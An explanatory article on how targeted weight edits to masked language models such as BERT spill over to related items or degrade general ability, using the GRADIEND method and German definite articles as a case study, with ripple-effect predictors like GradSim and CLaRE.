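# Side effects of targeted weight edits in masked language models: spillover to related items and broad degradation

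## Masked language models, weight edits and their two kinds of side effect

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. Such a model stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions of numbers that turn an input sentence into a prediction. A weight edit is a lasting change to those numbers, made to alter one chosen behaviour, such as which article the model puts before a masculine noun.

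A weight edit can have effects it was not trained to have. Spillover is a shift in related predictions, meaning ones that share a word, rule, subject or relation with the target. Broad degradation is a loss of ability on text unrelated to the edit. Either can change a probability on a sentence outside the training examples, so telling them apart takes some care. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) faced this problem in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, when they edited six language models to find out whether the models choose German articles by rule or from memory.

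### Predicting a hidden word

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) models its training task on the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from the 1950s. The model has to predict a random 15% of the tokens in each passage. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and BERT's vocabulary held 30,000 of them. A special mask token replaces 80% of the chosen tokens, so that "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is [MASK]". A random token replaces another 10% ("my dog is apple"), and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. Devlin and colleagues added these variations because the mask token does not appear when people later adapt the model to other tasks, and because the model has to keep track of every word in the passage if any word might have been replaced.

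Take the German sentence "[MASK] Hund schläft", in which "Hund" means dog and "schläft" means sleeps. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the steps from here to a prediction. The network produces a list of numbers for the hidden position. It multiplies that list by a table with an entry for every token, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

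P(word) = exp(score of the word) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary held only four words, with scores of 5 for "der", 3 for "ein" (a), 2 for "mein" (my) and 0 for "die". The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities are roughly 84%, 11%, 4% and 0.6%. Because the total is fixed, raising the probability of "die" takes probability from other words, so even a perfectly narrow edit changes more than one probability at its target position.

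The noun "Hund" determines the article here, and it comes after the gap. A left-to-right model, the kind behind chatbots, has to produce the article before it reaches the noun. Drechsel and colleagues included two such models and had to add a small classifier to each so that the prediction could use the words after the gap. Masked models need no such addition. They are also small by current standards. BERT came in versions of 110 million and 340 million weights, while the largest Llama 3, a left-to-right model, has 405 billion. Jurafsky and Martin note that people generally use masked models to interpret text, for example to label the names in a sentence, rather than to write it.

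### Weights, gradients and edits

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a hidden word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. With the four invented scores above, the loss is about 0.18 if the correct word is "der" and about 5.2 if it is "die", so it is much higher when the model is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right.

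The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each weight. Each number states how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Logistic Regression* compares training to a hiker in a canyon who looks for the steepest slope and walks down it. In symbols:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step. The chapter works through one step for a very small model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Its three weights all start at zero. One multiplies the number of positive words in the review, one multiplies the number of negative words, and the third is a constant. The training example is a positive review with three positive words and two negative words. The gradient for this example is −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives new weights of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The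 model's probability that this review is positive rises from 50% to about 67%.

The same step also changes the model's predictions for reviews it wasn't trained on. A review with five negative words and no positive ones also started at 50%, but the new weights wrongly raise its probability of being positive to about 63%. The single training example contained negative words, so the step raised the weight for negative words along with the others. In ordinary training, further examples correct this error. According to the chapter, negative reviews should push that weight below zero. A narrow edit has no such correction unless its designers include one.

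A weight edit has the same form as a training step:

edited weights = original weights + alpha × direction

The direction sets how much each weight moves relative to the others, and alpha, the edit strength, scales the whole change. Drechsel and colleagues obtain their directions with GRADIEND, a method that compresses gradients into a single number and decodes that number into a weight change. After the edit, the model uses the new weights for every sentence it reads, including sentences unrelated to the edit's purpose.

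### The German definite article

English has one definite article, "the". German has several, and the choice among them depends on two properties of the noun. One is grammatical gender, which for most objects has little to do with meaning. The other is case, which marks the noun's role in the sentence: broadly, nominative for the subject, accusative for the direct object, dative for the indirect object and genitive for a possessor. For singular nouns the forms are:

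| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

Each combination of gender and case is a cell. Six forms have to serve twelve cells, and only "den" belongs to a single one. Linguists call this sharing of forms syncretism. "Der" covers three cells:

- masculine nominative, as in "Der Hund schläft" (the dog sleeps)
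- feminine dative, as in "Ich helfe der Frau" (I help the woman)
- feminine genitive, as in "das Auto der Frau" (the woman's car)

Masculine nominative has neither its gender nor its case in common with the two feminine cells. All that links them is the word itself.

This overlap makes the articles useful for studying what a model has learned. Language models handle many points of grammar almost perfectly, but they could produce correct output in two quite different ways. A model could represent gender and case and derive the article from them, or it could have memorised which articles tend to occur in which contexts, without using the grammatical rule. Drechsel and colleagues treat these as rival hypotheses, and an edit can help to decide between them because they predict different side effects.

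Suppose an edit trains the model, on masculine nominative sentences only, to prefer "die" to "der", as in the ungrammatical "Die Hund schläft". If the model represents each combination of gender and case separately, the change should affect only masculine nominative sentences. If the model has a general representation of gender, masculine nouns might start to take feminine articles in other cases too, with "die" replacing "den" in the accusative. Both patterns follow grammatical categories. If the model has instead tied the change to the word "der", "die" should also become more likely in "Ich helfe der Frau", where no rule of gender or case would put it.

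### Four outcomes of an edit

The table below shows four possible outcomes of this imaginary edit, using invented numbers. The first three columns of figures give the probability of "die" in the gap, before and after the edit. The last gives the share of hidden words that the model fills in correctly in neutral text, which contains no articles.

| Outcome | "… Hund schläft" (target) | "Ich sehe … Hund" (same gender, other case) | "Ich helfe … Frau" (same word, other gender and case) | Correct in neutral text |
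|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target changes | 1% → 20% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 60% → 60% |
| Related items change as they should | 1% → 20% | 1% → 12% | 1% → 1% | 60% → 60% |
| Related items change as they should not | 1% → 20% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 12% | 60% → 60% |
| Everything gets worse | 1% → 20% | 1% → 9% | 1% → 10% | 60% → 31% |

"Ich sehe … Hund" ("I see … dog") normally takes "den". A shift towards "die" counts as proper only in the sense that it follows from treating "Hund" as feminine. Factual edits give a more natural example. If an edit moves a company's headquarters from Paris to Rome, the model's answer about the company's country should also change, but its answers about other companies in Paris should not.

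Spillover in the general sense is any shift in related items that the edit was not trained to produce, whether or not the shift agrees with the rule. Drechsel and colleagues use the word more strictly, for shifts in cells that share the article but are grammatically unrelated. They found a mixture of rule-like and word-bound effects in the German models, so a real edit may not fit into one row.

In the case of broad degradation, the three article columns alone would suggest a bit of both kinds of spillover. Only the collapse on neutral text shows the degradation. This is a practical danger because a stronger edit usually makes the intended effect easier to see. Drechsel and colleagues warn that large updates can change article predictions simply by damaging the model's general ability to predict words.

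Spillover is evidence about how the model stores a behaviour, but broad degradation is not. If training on one cell moves another cell while predictions on neutral text stay intact, the model probably handles the two cells with some of the same weights, and the pattern of affected cells indicates what they have in common for the model. If the edit damages the weights broadly, the model gets articles wrong for the same reason that it gets everything else wrong, so the errors show only that the edit was too crude. A smaller alpha may fix degradation, whereas spillover that persists in a weak edit requires a different direction, if one exists.

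Even clean spillover is limited evidence. Drechsel and colleagues change the weights along one direction at a time, and they concede that this mainly reveals mechanisms that a single direction can express. The method could miss a rule that the model applies in a more scattered or context-dependent way.

### The measures

Probability change, or delta P, is a word's mean probability over one dataset after the edit minus its mean probability before the edit. In the German study, each dataset contains sentences from one cell, and "Der" and "der" count as the same word. Delta P is measured in percentage points, so a rise from 1% to 1.5% is a change of 0.5 points, even though the word has become 50% more likely. Because delta P is an average, it can also hide changes in individual sentences. If the probability rises by two points in half the sentences and falls by two in the other half, delta P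 is zero.

Cohen's d puts the change in proportion to the ordinary variation among sentences:

d = (mean after − mean before) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the probabilities scatter around their mean, and "pooled" means that it combines the scatter before and after the edit. A rise of 0.5 points gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1 point, but only 0.025 if it is 20 points. By Jacob Cohen's convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels don't measure practical importance. If a model almost always gives a word a probability near zero, the standard deviation is tiny, and a shift too small for users to notice can still produce a sizeable d.

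The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the edit made no difference (the null hypothesis). Drechsel and colleagues compute p-values with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "before" and "after" among the measurements many times and counts how often a shuffle produces a difference at least as large as the real one. If 4 shuffles in 10,000 do so, p is about 0.0004. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when p falls below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.05 or 0.01.

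With thousands of test sentences, even a tiny shift can produce a small p-value if it is consistent. One edit to GermanBERT, a German version of BERT, raised the probability of "die" in feminine genitive sentences by an amount that rounds to 0.00 points, yet p was below 0.001 and d was 0.12. Those figures imply that the standard deviation was less than about 0.05 points and that the model gave "die" almost no chance in such sentences before or after the edit.

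A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If a model fills in 600 of 1,000 hidden words correctly, its score is 60% and the interval runs from about 57% to 63%. With 10,000 words and the same score, the interval narrows to roughly 59% to 61%. Researchers often calculate such intervals with the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets from the original, allowing items to repeat, and measures how much the score varies among them.

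People who use p-values and confidence intervals professionally often misread them. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers. Many mistook the p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true, or statistical significance for practical importance. Another common error was to think that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, when the 95% is how often intervals calculated this way contain the true value over many samples. Some misreadings were less frequent when participants saw an estimate with its confidence interval instead of a p-value, but error rates stayed high.

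## Computing a narrow edit from gradients

The simplest way to edit a model is to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new examples. To make "die" more likely before masculine nouns, a researcher could take the sentence "[MASK] Hund schläft", label "die" as the correct word and run a few training steps. This would raise the probability of "die" but also change other predictions.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's score is the word's current probability, minus 1 if the word is the declared answer. In the earlier example with a four-word vocabulary, "der" had a probability of 84% and "die" 0.6%. If "die" is the declared answer, the gradient is +0.84 for "der", +0.11 for "ein", +0.04 for "mein" and −0.99 for "die". A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of "die" and lowers the score of "der", but it also lowers the scores of "ein" and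 "mein", which have nothing to do with the edit.

The model calculates the scores from every word in the sentence, so the gradient also covers the weights that process "Hund", "schläft" and the position of the gap. Many changes would lower the loss on this sentence, such as making "die" more likely before masculine nouns, before "Hund", before any noun or at the start of any sentence. A training step generally makes all of these changes to some degree.

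### Subtracting one gradient from another

GRADIEND, short for "gradient encoder decoder", uses two gradients for each sentence. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, developed the method to change gender, racial and religious bias in language models. One of their example sentences is "Alice explained the vision as best [MASK] could", where "she" fits the name and "he" does not. The method computes the gradient for the correct word and the gradient for an alternative, then subtracts:

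difference = gradient for the correct word − gradient for the alternative

The idea is that changes common to both words cancel, which leaves the part that concerns the choice between them. At the level of the scores, the cancellation is exact:

| | der | ein | mein | die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for "der" (correct) | −0.16 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Gradient for "die" (alternative) | +0.84 | +0.11 | +0.04 | −0.99 |
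| Difference | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The terms for "ein" and "mein" cancel in the difference. Adding the difference raises "die" and lowers "der" by the same amount. Ordinary training subtracts its gradient, but this edit adds the difference because the minus sign is already included.

The cancellation is less complete in the weights. The difference still depends on how the model computed the scores of "der" and "die" in this sentence, so it also reflects "Hund" and "schläft". GRADIEND reduces their influence by training on thousands of sentences and compressing each gradient into a single number.

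### The encoder and the decoder

GRADIEND is itself a neural network, with gradients as its input and output. Let n be the number of weights to edit, and let g be the input gradient, a list of n numbers. The encoder turns g into one number, h:

h = tanh(We · g + be)

We is a list of n learned numbers. The dot means that the encoder multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of We and adds up the results. It then adds be, a single learned number, and the function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The decoder turns h back into a list of n numbers:

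dec(h) = h × Wd + bd

Wd and bd are also lists of n learned numbers. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the decoder's output match the difference between the two gradients:

loss = sum over the n weights of (decoder output − difference)²

The training data contain no correct values for h. But h is the only route from input to output, so the network can reduce its error only by giving different values of h to sentences that need different changes. For the edit between masculine and feminine nominative, masculine sentences need a change from "der" to "die" and feminine sentences need the reverse. In a successful run, h ends up near +1 for one group and near −1 for the other.

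The edit itself no longer needs the encoder. A researcher sets h by hand, usually to +1 or −1, and adds the decoded direction to the model:

edited weights = original weights + alpha × dec(h)

GRADIEND has 3n + 1 parameters, because We, Wd and bd have n entries each and be is a single number. According to GRADIEND's *Tutorial*, it is by default about three times as large as the model it edits. For the 3.2-billion-weight LLaMA model in the German study, that is nearly 10 billion parameters.

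The edit is also dense, meaning it in principle changes every selected weight. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, later added a way to discard the less important weights before training. They tested it on the edit between masculine and feminine nominative. Keeping only a tenth of the weights achieved most of the possible memory savings, and the probability shifts stayed about as large unless they discarded far more weights. A small share of the weights therefore seems to produce most of the intended effect.

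### Choosing the weights and the gradients

The prediction head, the last layers of a masked model, turns the model's internal numbers into word scores. Drechsel and Herbold left the head out of their debiasing edits, which covered all other weights, including the embeddings that represent input tokens as numbers. They wanted to change the model itself rather than just its final word choice. An edit to the head alone could make "she" more likely without changing how the rest of the model processes gender. The software always excludes prediction heads, according to GRADIEND's *Training Arguments*.

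In the debiasing study, the encoder's input was the gradient for the correct word. This works poorly for German articles because the models often give the right one a probability close to 1. The correct word's entry in the gradient is its probability minus 1, so it is −0.16 at a probability of 84% but only −0.001 at 99.9%. Drechsel and colleagues found that such tiny inputs made training unstable. The alternative usually has a low probability, so its gradient stays large. They gave the encoder that gradient instead and kept the difference between the two gradients as the decoder's target. This combination is now the software's default.

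An edit between two cells should leave the other ten unchanged. For those ten, the German study used identity pairs, in which the alternative word is the same as the correct one. The two gradients are then equal, so their difference is zero and GRADIEND learns to output no change. Identity pairs are off by default in the software, although GRADIEND's documentation describes them as important for data with more than two classes.

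Identity pairs also affect bd. The decoder outputs bd even when h is zero, so GRADIEND has to bring both close to zero to output no change for an identity pair. In the debiasing study, which did not use identity pairs, bd was far from negligible. The most balanced version of BERT in that study used h = 0, so its whole edit was alpha × bd. This edit cut the average probability of male names in a set of test sentences from 54% to 49%.

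### From Wikipedia sentences to new weights

The sentences used for the edit from "der" to "die" in the nominative come from German Wikipedia. Drechsel and colleagues sorted sentences into the twelve cells with spaCy, a program that labels the grammatical properties of words. They kept sentences of 50 to 500 characters in which every occurrence of the article belonged to the same cell, and dropped sentences with many articles or names. The masculine nominative dataset has 34,350 sentences. The feminine nominative dataset has 61,328, the most of any cell, and the neuter dative dataset has the fewest, 16,075. They used 80% of the sentences in each cell for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test.

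Training then combines three kinds of example:

- In masculine nominative sentences, "der" is correct and "die" is the alternative.
- In feminine nominative sentences, "die" is correct and "der" is the alternative.
- In the other ten cells, the correct article is also the alternative.

Each training step uses gradients averaged over 32 sentences (4 for LLaMA) from one cell, and training cycles through the cells. A run has 5,000 steps, so each cell gets a little over 400, and about five in six steps use identity pairs.

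Drechsel and colleagues trained each GRADIEND three times from different random starting values, to guard against failed runs. They kept the run in which h correlated best with the expected values, which were +1 and −1 for the two target cells and 0 for the rest. In the debiasing study, Drechsel and Herbold found that a run sometimes gave both target classes the same value of h. Of three runs for the smaller BERT model, one reached a correlation of only 0.08, while the others reached about 0.71. For the German nominative edit, the selected runs reached 0.96 with GermanBERT and 0.98 with GBERT, a larger German model.

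This selection tests only the encoder, so a run with a high correlation can be selected even if another run's decoder would have produced fewer side effects.

To finish the edit, the researchers set h to the sign that stands for changing "der" to "die" and used a test on neutral text to choose alpha, which was 0.01 for GermanBERT. They then added the scaled direction to the original weights, producing a new model that runs like any other.

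The GRADIEND software is open source, and its package page lists the datasets and an example script for the German articles. Anyone who uses it to repeat the study needs to switch on the identity pairs.

### Errors in the labels

Some sentences are sorted into the wrong cell. Drechsel and colleagues checked 20 sentences from each cell by hand and put the overall accuracy at 82 to 83%. All 20 masculine accusative sentences were correct, but accuracy was only 70% for feminine accusative, masculine genitive and neuter genitive. These figures are rough because the samples are small; if 16 of 20 labels are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

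Some of the errors involve words that are not singular definite articles. "Der", for example, can also be a relative pronoun, as in "der Hund, der schläft" (the dog that is sleeping). Such sentences add noise but don't systematically favour any other cell.

Sentences assigned to the wrong cell are a bigger problem for a study of side effects. Of 23 articles that spaCy labelled masculine genitive, 7 were neuter genitive. An edit trained on sentences labelled masculine genitive would therefore also be trained on many neuter ones, so a shift in the neuter cell would not be clean evidence of spillover. The same mislabelling in the test data could make an effect on the target look like an effect on a related item.

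This problem is smaller for the nominative edit. Only 1 of the 25 articles labelled masculine nominative belonged to another cell, and none of the 25 labelled feminine nominative did. Each group also contained 4 words that were not singular definite articles. Drechsel and colleagues found similar patterns in the cleaner and noisier datasets, so label errors probably do not explain their main result. They could still distort the size of individual effects, especially in the genitive.

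### The classifier added to left-to-right models

In the debiasing study, the name comes before the pronoun, so left-to-right models could use the text before the gap. In the German sentences, the noun comes after the gap, so GermanGPT-2 and LLaMA needed an added classifier. Drechsel and colleagues gave each model the whole sentence with a mask token in the gap and trained the classifier to choose among the six articles.

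The classifier's input is the average of the model's internal outputs at the next few positions after the gap, three for GermanGPT-2 and five for LLaMA. Averaging too few positions might miss a noun that follows an adjective, while averaging too many would dilute the information from the noun with that from other words. Training the classifier did not change the model's own weights. Drechsel and colleagues concede that the classifier's accuracy was "not too great" for a choice among six options, but considered it good enough for training GRADIEND.

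The classifier weakens the comparison with masked models in two ways. A masked model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, while the classifier spreads it over six articles, so a change of one percentage point does not mean the same in both. The gradients also pass through the classifier before they reach the model, so the resulting direction depends partly on the classifier and its mistakes, even though the classifier was not part of the original model.

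The encoder's results were indeed worse for these models. Across all the edits, correlations with the expected values were 0.51 to 0.71 for GermanGPT-2 and 0.51 to 0.67 for LLaMA, but all above 0.90 for GermanBERT and GBERT. The classifier can't be the whole explanation, because EuroBERT, a multilingual masked model with no added classifier, also had correlations of only 0.51 to 0.73.

Drechsel and colleagues saw less spillover in LLaMA, the largest of the six models, and suggested that larger models may rely less on memorisation. But LLaMA also differs from the four masked models in its classifier and its left-to-right design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

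### Why identity pairs do not guarantee locality

An identity pair trains GRADIEND to output no change when it receives a particular gradient. To make the edit, however, the researcher sets h to +1 or −1 without giving the encoder any gradient, then adds the decoded direction to weights that the model uses for all twelve cells. The change therefore remains in place even when the sentence is in the feminine dative.

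The identity pairs also have little effect on the direction itself. Suppose the encoder's output h were exactly +1 for masculine nominative sentences, −1 for feminine nominative sentences and 0 for identity pairs. For the identity pairs, h × Wd would then be zero whatever Wd contained, so they would have no influence on Wd and would only push bd towards zero.

In that ideal case, the Wd that minimizes the squared loss is the weight change that raises "die" relative to "der", averaged over masculine and feminine nominative sentences in equal parts. That calculation doesn't measure whether the same change would also raise "die" in a feminine dative sentence. Real training only approximates this solution, but it doesn't measure that effect either.

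Drechsel and colleagues also found signs that the encoder had not learned to distinguish the cells. They gave the encoder gradients for the same change of article in other cells, such as the gradient for "die" in feminine dative sentences, where "der" is correct. In the masked models, h often had the same sign for these gradients as for the trained masculine sentences, whereas an encoder that responded only to the target cells would have given values near zero.

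The identity pairs could not easily have prevented this. During training, feminine dative sentences appeared only with the gradient for the correct word, "der". When the model already gives "der" a high probability, that gradient is close to zero, so h can stay near zero because the input is small. The encoder can therefore do well on identity pairs without learning to detect the feminine dative.

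A more direct safeguard would apply the edit during training and penalise any change in the model's predictions for the other ten cells. Some knowledge editors that learn to predict weight changes use such a penalty. GRADIEND's loss only compares gradients. The researchers use the edited model's predictions later, when they choose alpha and measure the effects.

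## Why an edit reaches items it was not trained on

GRADIEND's training does not measure how an edit affects the other cells. For a small edit, a short calculation can estimate in advance the effect on an item, such as the word "die" in "Ich helfe [MASK] Frau", using only the weight change and the item's gradient.

### A first-order estimate

Let u be the list of changes that the edit adds to the n weights, and let g be the gradient of the item's log-probability. If one entry of g is 2, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the log-probability by about 0.002. Adding up these contributions over all the weights gives

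change in log P ≈ g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + gₙuₙ = g · u

The dot product g · u also equals the length of g times the length of u times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose an edit takes a step along its target's gradient and raises the target's log-probability by 0.5. If a related item's gradient has the same length and a cosine of 0.6 with the target's, that item's log-probability rises by about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This multiplies its probability by e^0.3, or about 1.35, so an item that started at 2% ends at about 2.7%. At a cosine of −0.6 it would fall to about 1.5%, and it would stay at 2% only if the cosine were zero.

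A cosine of 0.6 is very unlikely to arise by chance. GermanBERT has 109 million weights, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.0001. The two items must therefore depend on many of the same weights in much the same way.

A related item's delta P can be small even when the edit has more than a slight effect on it. If the item starts at a probability of 0.01%, the same gain of 0.3 adds less than 0.004 percentage points.

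The formula holds for any small weight change, including GRADIEND's, where u is alpha × dec(h). A researcher could calculate g · u for "die" in a sample of feminine dative sentences before applying the edit.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The estimate assumes that log P changes linearly with the weights, but the gradient changes as the weights move. In the small review classifier, the training step raised the probability of "positive" from 50% to 67% for the training review and to 63% for the all-negative one. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.58, and the first-order estimates are 71% and 66%, both a little too high.

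With a learning rate ten times smaller, the error in the training review's estimated log-probability falls from 0.06 to 0.0006. The error shrinks with the square of the step, so the estimate is very good for tiny edits and quickly gets worse for larger ones. Large enough edits can even give impossible probabilities. For an item that starts at 2%, an estimated log-probability gain of more than 3.9 would mean a probability above 100%.

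The German models also respond nonlinearly. When Drechsel and colleagues increased alpha for one of the edits from "der" to "die" in GermanBERT, the probability of "die" rose only up to a point, which a first-order estimate would not predict because it is linear in alpha.

How far a language model's weights can change before the estimate fails has to be tested by experiment. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often followed first-order behaviour when they posed the task as filling in a masked word. This is encouraging for BERT-like models, but *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this does not always happen.

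Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested something similar by changing activations, the numbers that a model's internal units produce while it reads a sentence. In two sizes of BERT, about 92% of the sampled units had a nearly linear effect on the probability of the correct word when the change was moderate. Predictions became less accurate when they changed many units at once or by larger amounts, but with 4,096 units the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was still at least 0.7. However, they did not change the weights, whereas a GRADIEND edit changes nearly all of them together.

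### Competition between words in the same gap

An edit can also move a word without changing its score, because the probabilities in a gap have to add up to 1. The table shows what happens in the earlier four-word example if an edit changes the score of only one word:

| | der | ein | mein | die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Score of "die" raised by 5 | 46% | 6% | 2% | 46% |
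| Score of "der" lowered by 1 | 66% | 24% | 9% | 1.2% |

In the second row, the probabilities of the other three words all fall by the same factor, so "der" loses by far the most percentage points. In the third row, the probability of "die" roughly doubles although its score is unchanged. A rise in the probability of "die" in some other cell is therefore weak evidence that the edit raised the score of "die" there. The edit may only have lowered the score of "der", in which case "ein" and "mein" should rise by the same factor as "die". Measuring several words in each gap helps to separate the two explanations.

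When ordinary training lowers a word's score, it also changes the scores of the other words. The gradient for "die" has entries for those words in proportion to their probabilities, so a step that lowers "die" raises the score of "der" by 0.84 but that of "ein" by only 0.11. As a result, "der" rises from 84% to 92%, while "ein" falls from 11% to 6%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, in which probability moves from unlikely words to the most likely one. The effect is stronger when the rejected word was already improbable. GRADIEND subtracts one gradient from another, which removes these extra entries at the level of the scores.

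A formula by Ren and Sutherland, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to chatbots that refuse harmless requests, combines the two routes. It estimates the effect of one training step on another sentence as a product of three factors:

- the push on each word's score in the training sentence
- the degree to which a push on scores in the training sentence carries over to scores in the other sentence
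- the conversion of the other sentence's scores into probabilities

The middle factor is large when the gradients are similar, and competition affects the result through the last factor. The remaining error grows with the square of the learning rate, as it does in the review classifier.

### Gradient similarity between facts

Researchers who edit facts have tested whether similar gradients really do predict side effects. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure called GradSim:

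GradSim(x, y) = cosine between the gradient of P(answer to x) and the gradient of P(answer to y)

Here x is the fact to be edited and y is a related fact. Using P instead of log P makes no difference, because their gradients point in the same direction. Qin and colleagues edited the left-to-right models GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 with ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite weights in the layers thought to store facts. They then checked whether related facts changed as they should. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should give his language as Arabic.

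The correlation between GradSim and success on the related facts reached 0.85. The data points fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either of them, so the correlation may overstate how well GradSim predicts success.

Some of the failures fit the first-order account well. After the edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar, and the edit made "Syria" more likely in both. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked for his language, and GradSim was much higher for this wrong answer than for "Arabic". Gradient similarity thus seems to indicate which other answers an edit will change, whether or not the changes make sense.

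The benchmark also contains facts that should stay the same after the edit. For these, however, Qin and colleagues report in an appendix that they found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability. They take this as confirmation that GradSim matters where knowledge is supposed to change. But it is a serious problem for predicting spillover, because the facts that should stay the same are the ones at risk. The first-order account does not explain the difference either, because g · u does not depend on whether a change is desirable.

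Several features of the test could explain the missing correlation. GradSim compares the gradients of two facts, but an edit's effect on a fact depends on that fact's gradient and the actual weight change, which may not match the target's gradient because ROME and MEMIT do not just step along it. GradSim is also a cosine, so it ignores the gradients' lengths. Qin and colleagues measured rises as positive and falls as negative, so GradSim could show no correlation even if it predicts the size of a change but not its direction. Until these explanations are tested, the evidence supports GradSim as a predictor of successful updates, but not of spillover.

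Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later found much the same split in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They applied five editing methods to the model GPT-J and sorted the edits into thirds by gradient similarity. For most methods, edits with higher similarity updated related facts more successfully, but similarity was less strongly linked to damage to facts that should stay the same.

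Damage was more closely linked to the facts' keys. A key is the list of numbers that enters the edited layer when the model processes a fact. The layer multiplies the key by a table of weights, W, so an edit that adds ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔW × key. Suppose the edit makes the smallest weight change that produces the desired output for its target. For another fact whose key has the same magnitude, the layer's output then changes by the target's output change multiplied by the cosine between the two keys. At a cosine of 0.8, the other fact receives 80% of the target's change. This proportion holds at the edited layer's output even for large edits, but later layers can alter it.

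Huang and colleagues found more damage when the keys of the facts to be preserved lay close to the edited key, and a dense cluster of such keys was the clearest warning sign. They describe these patterns as correlations because they compared naturally occurring groups of facts and did not vary the keys experimentally.

### Similar representations

Keys are one example of a model's internal representation of a fact. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that edits affect facts with similar representations more than other facts, even when the similar facts are not factually linked. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues used this idea to build a predictor called CLaRE in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Findings of ACL 2026).

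CLaRE takes the model's activations at the last token of a fact's subject, from the last of the layers that earlier work identified as important for storing facts. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the activations for two facts. This requires no gradients, and for Llama 3 it takes about 16 kilobytes of storage per fact, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient.

For each of three models, Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs, each with an edited fact and a control fact. They applied five editing methods and measured how much the log-probability of the control fact's original answer changed in either direction. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five methods, where 1 would mean that the predictor ranked the pairs perfectly.

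| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison, but the size of the correlations is less certain. Baser and colleagues selected the pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample, where most effects may be small. Their results for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. For the shift in all of the model's output scores, CLaRE's correlations are 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison but 0.62 to 0.71 in a layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs. Even the lower figures are well above GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47 on that measure.

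Side effects were small below a CLaRE score of about 0.7 and increased sharply above it. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship scored above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427. Facts with high scores are at greater risk, but an edit does not always damage them. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden scored 0.88, but an edit that moved Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07.

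Baser and colleagues list other such exceptions, including one with a change of 2.12, which they also call minimal. A change of that size multiplies or divides a probability by about eight. Edits with side effects this large are far outside the range where a first-order estimate is reliable, which may partly explain why GradSim performed worse.

CLaRE was tested on facts in left-to-right models. A version for German articles would have no subject token to use, so it could compare a masked model's activations at the masked position instead. This version would need its own test, because CLaRE's correlation with side effects does not establish their cause.

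### Shared directions and weights in the German models

The encoder result mentioned earlier from the German study is one piece of evidence about what the cells share inside a model. In masked models, h often had the same sign for the same swap of articles in different cells. Since h depends on the dot product We · g, the gradient for "die" in a feminine dative sentence must resemble the gradient for "die" in a masculine nominative one in the respects the encoder learned to detect. Gradients from neutral text gave values near zero, so the encoder did not react this way to everything.

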